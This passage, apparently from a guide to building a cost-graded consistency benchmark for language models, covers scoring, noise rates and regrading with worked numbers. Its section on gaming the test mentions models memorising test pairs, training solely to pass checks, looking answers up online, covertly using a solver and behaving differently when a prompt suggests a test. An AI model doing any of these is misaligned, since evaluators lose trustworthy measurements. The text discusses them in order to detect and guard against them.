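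A tester can avoid cutoffs by using a statistical model to estimate how the chance of a mismatch rises with the measured cost. In a separate report, NIST applied regression models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, estimating both the difficulty of each item and the accuracy of each language model. A tester could add the cost of each pair to a similar regression.

Averages can mislead even when cost is not a factor. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average success across different wordings. In 53% of the pairs, one model did better if one correct answer across five wordings was enough, and the other did better if all five answers had to be correct.

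A pair's grade depends on the proof system and the list of procedures. Suppose 60 of the 200 grade 3 pairs are pigeonhole pairs, which a counting procedure would settle within the budget. On those 60, model A's excess disagreement is 50 points and model B's is 10. When the tester moves them to grade 2, that grade's excess disagreement becomes 30.8 for A and 19.2 for B, and the scores become 16.3 and 19.7. Model A still comes out ahead, but its lead shrinks from 6.3 points to 3.5, which could be due to chance. The tester should repeat this check with at least one other proof system and report whether the ranking changes.

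Even a small change to the rules can change the length of a proof. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) describes a generator of logic problems with a known proof depth, and checks whether any single rule can replace several others. Its arithmetic rules include a shortcut from "P scores below Q" to "P is not higher than Q", which otherwise takes two rules. A proof that uses this shortcut repeatedly would be much shorter than the problem's designer intended.

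A user may reasonably object that a contradiction does the same harm however hard it was to avoid. Grading doesn't answer this objection, so the tester should also publish a flat score, which for users should be the raw rate of disagreement, including noise. If model A's noise rate is 6 points in every grade and model B's is 3, A contradicts itself on 30.3% of pairs in grades 1 to 3 and B on 25%. A user whose questions are spread evenly over the three grades might sensibly choose B, even though A makes better use of its budget.

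### Ways to game or spoil the test

A low score can hide bad behaviour, and a high one can come from bad items. The test needs some measurements beyond disagreement to catch both:

| Problem | Effect on the score | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answers | no disagreement | the model also gives matching answers where they should differ |
| Random answers | noise cancels the disagreement | the noise rate is close to 50% |
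| Blanket abstention | no disagreement | the model answers few questions, even in grade 1 |
| Memorised pairs | too little disagreement | disagreement is higher on new pairs |
| Mislabelled items | too much disagreement | good models all fail the same items |

A tester who scores all the pairs together can easily miss a model that gives constant answers. If 90% of the pairs are equivalent, a model that always answers "yes" would get 90% right. *SCRBench* found that overall accuracy hid this kind of bias in some weaker models, so the tester should report scores for equivalent and non-equivalent pairs separately.

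Because noise is subtracted, a model that tosses a coin for every question has an excess disagreement of zero, the same as a perfect model. Less extreme noise also lowers a bad model's excess. A model that always says "yes" to one version and "no" to the other has an excess disagreement of 100 points. If it randomly gives the opposite of its usual answer a quarter of the time, the excess drops to 25 points, although it still contradicts itself on 62.5% of pairs. The tester should therefore publish the noise rate next to the excess, and treat a high noise rate in grade 1 as a fault in its own right.

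Testers should break down abstentions by question type. Gu and Chen examined 119 "Cannot be determined" answers from GPT-5.4 at high effort, and all of them were on CRTBench's "all" and "some" questions. The model gave this answer to 24 of the 50 base questions in that category, before any rewriting, and to 38 of the 50 double negations. A tester who checked only whether the answers matched would have counted some of these as consistent. The scoring rule from grade 4 also helps here, because on questions with known answers, a model that always abstains earns no points, while one that answers the easy questions correctly earns a point for each.

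A model that has seen the test in training may have memorised the pairs. NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. The tester can also use a program to generate new pairs in the same grades. If a model's excess disagreement is 5 points on the published pairs and 18 on new ones, its score on the published pairs is a poor measure of its consistency.

Developers could also train a model to do well on consistency tests without improving its answers. Paleka and colleagues warn of this and suggest drawing checks at random, or using another program to search for the checks the model is most likely to fail. A tester could also withhold one rewriting rule from all published examples and see whether the model does worse on it.

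Models sometimes find other loopholes, such as looking up the answers online. NAAIMES recommends reading the transcripts and disabling internet access unless the task needs it. In a cost-graded test with a "no tools" budget, the tester should look above all for hidden use of a solver. The guide also warns that models may behave differently when the prompt suggests a test, as a list of 400 conditions on Ann and Ben surely does.

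Mislabelled items have the opposite effect, because they penalise models for correct answers. If 3% of the grade 1 pairs are not really equivalent and their correct answers differ, a perfect model has an excess disagreement of 3 points, a third of model A's total. When several strong models fail the same item in the same way, the tester should check the item before counting the failures against the models. Gu and Chen reviewed CRTBench's families by hand and, before the final test, corrected the wrong labels they found, but did not measure how often independent reviewers agreed.

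A program can check the formulas more reliably than a person. The generator in *Certify What You Plant* attaches a certificate to each problem, containing the proof, the premises it needs and a query that a solver can run to confirm the label. If neither the statement nor its negation follows from the premises, the certificate instead contains small example situations that show this. A separate checker, which shares no code with the generator, passed all 540 certificates in a trial and caught every deliberate error that made a certificate invalid. The certificates can't show that the English matches the formula, so the tester still needs someone to translate the sentences back into formulas.
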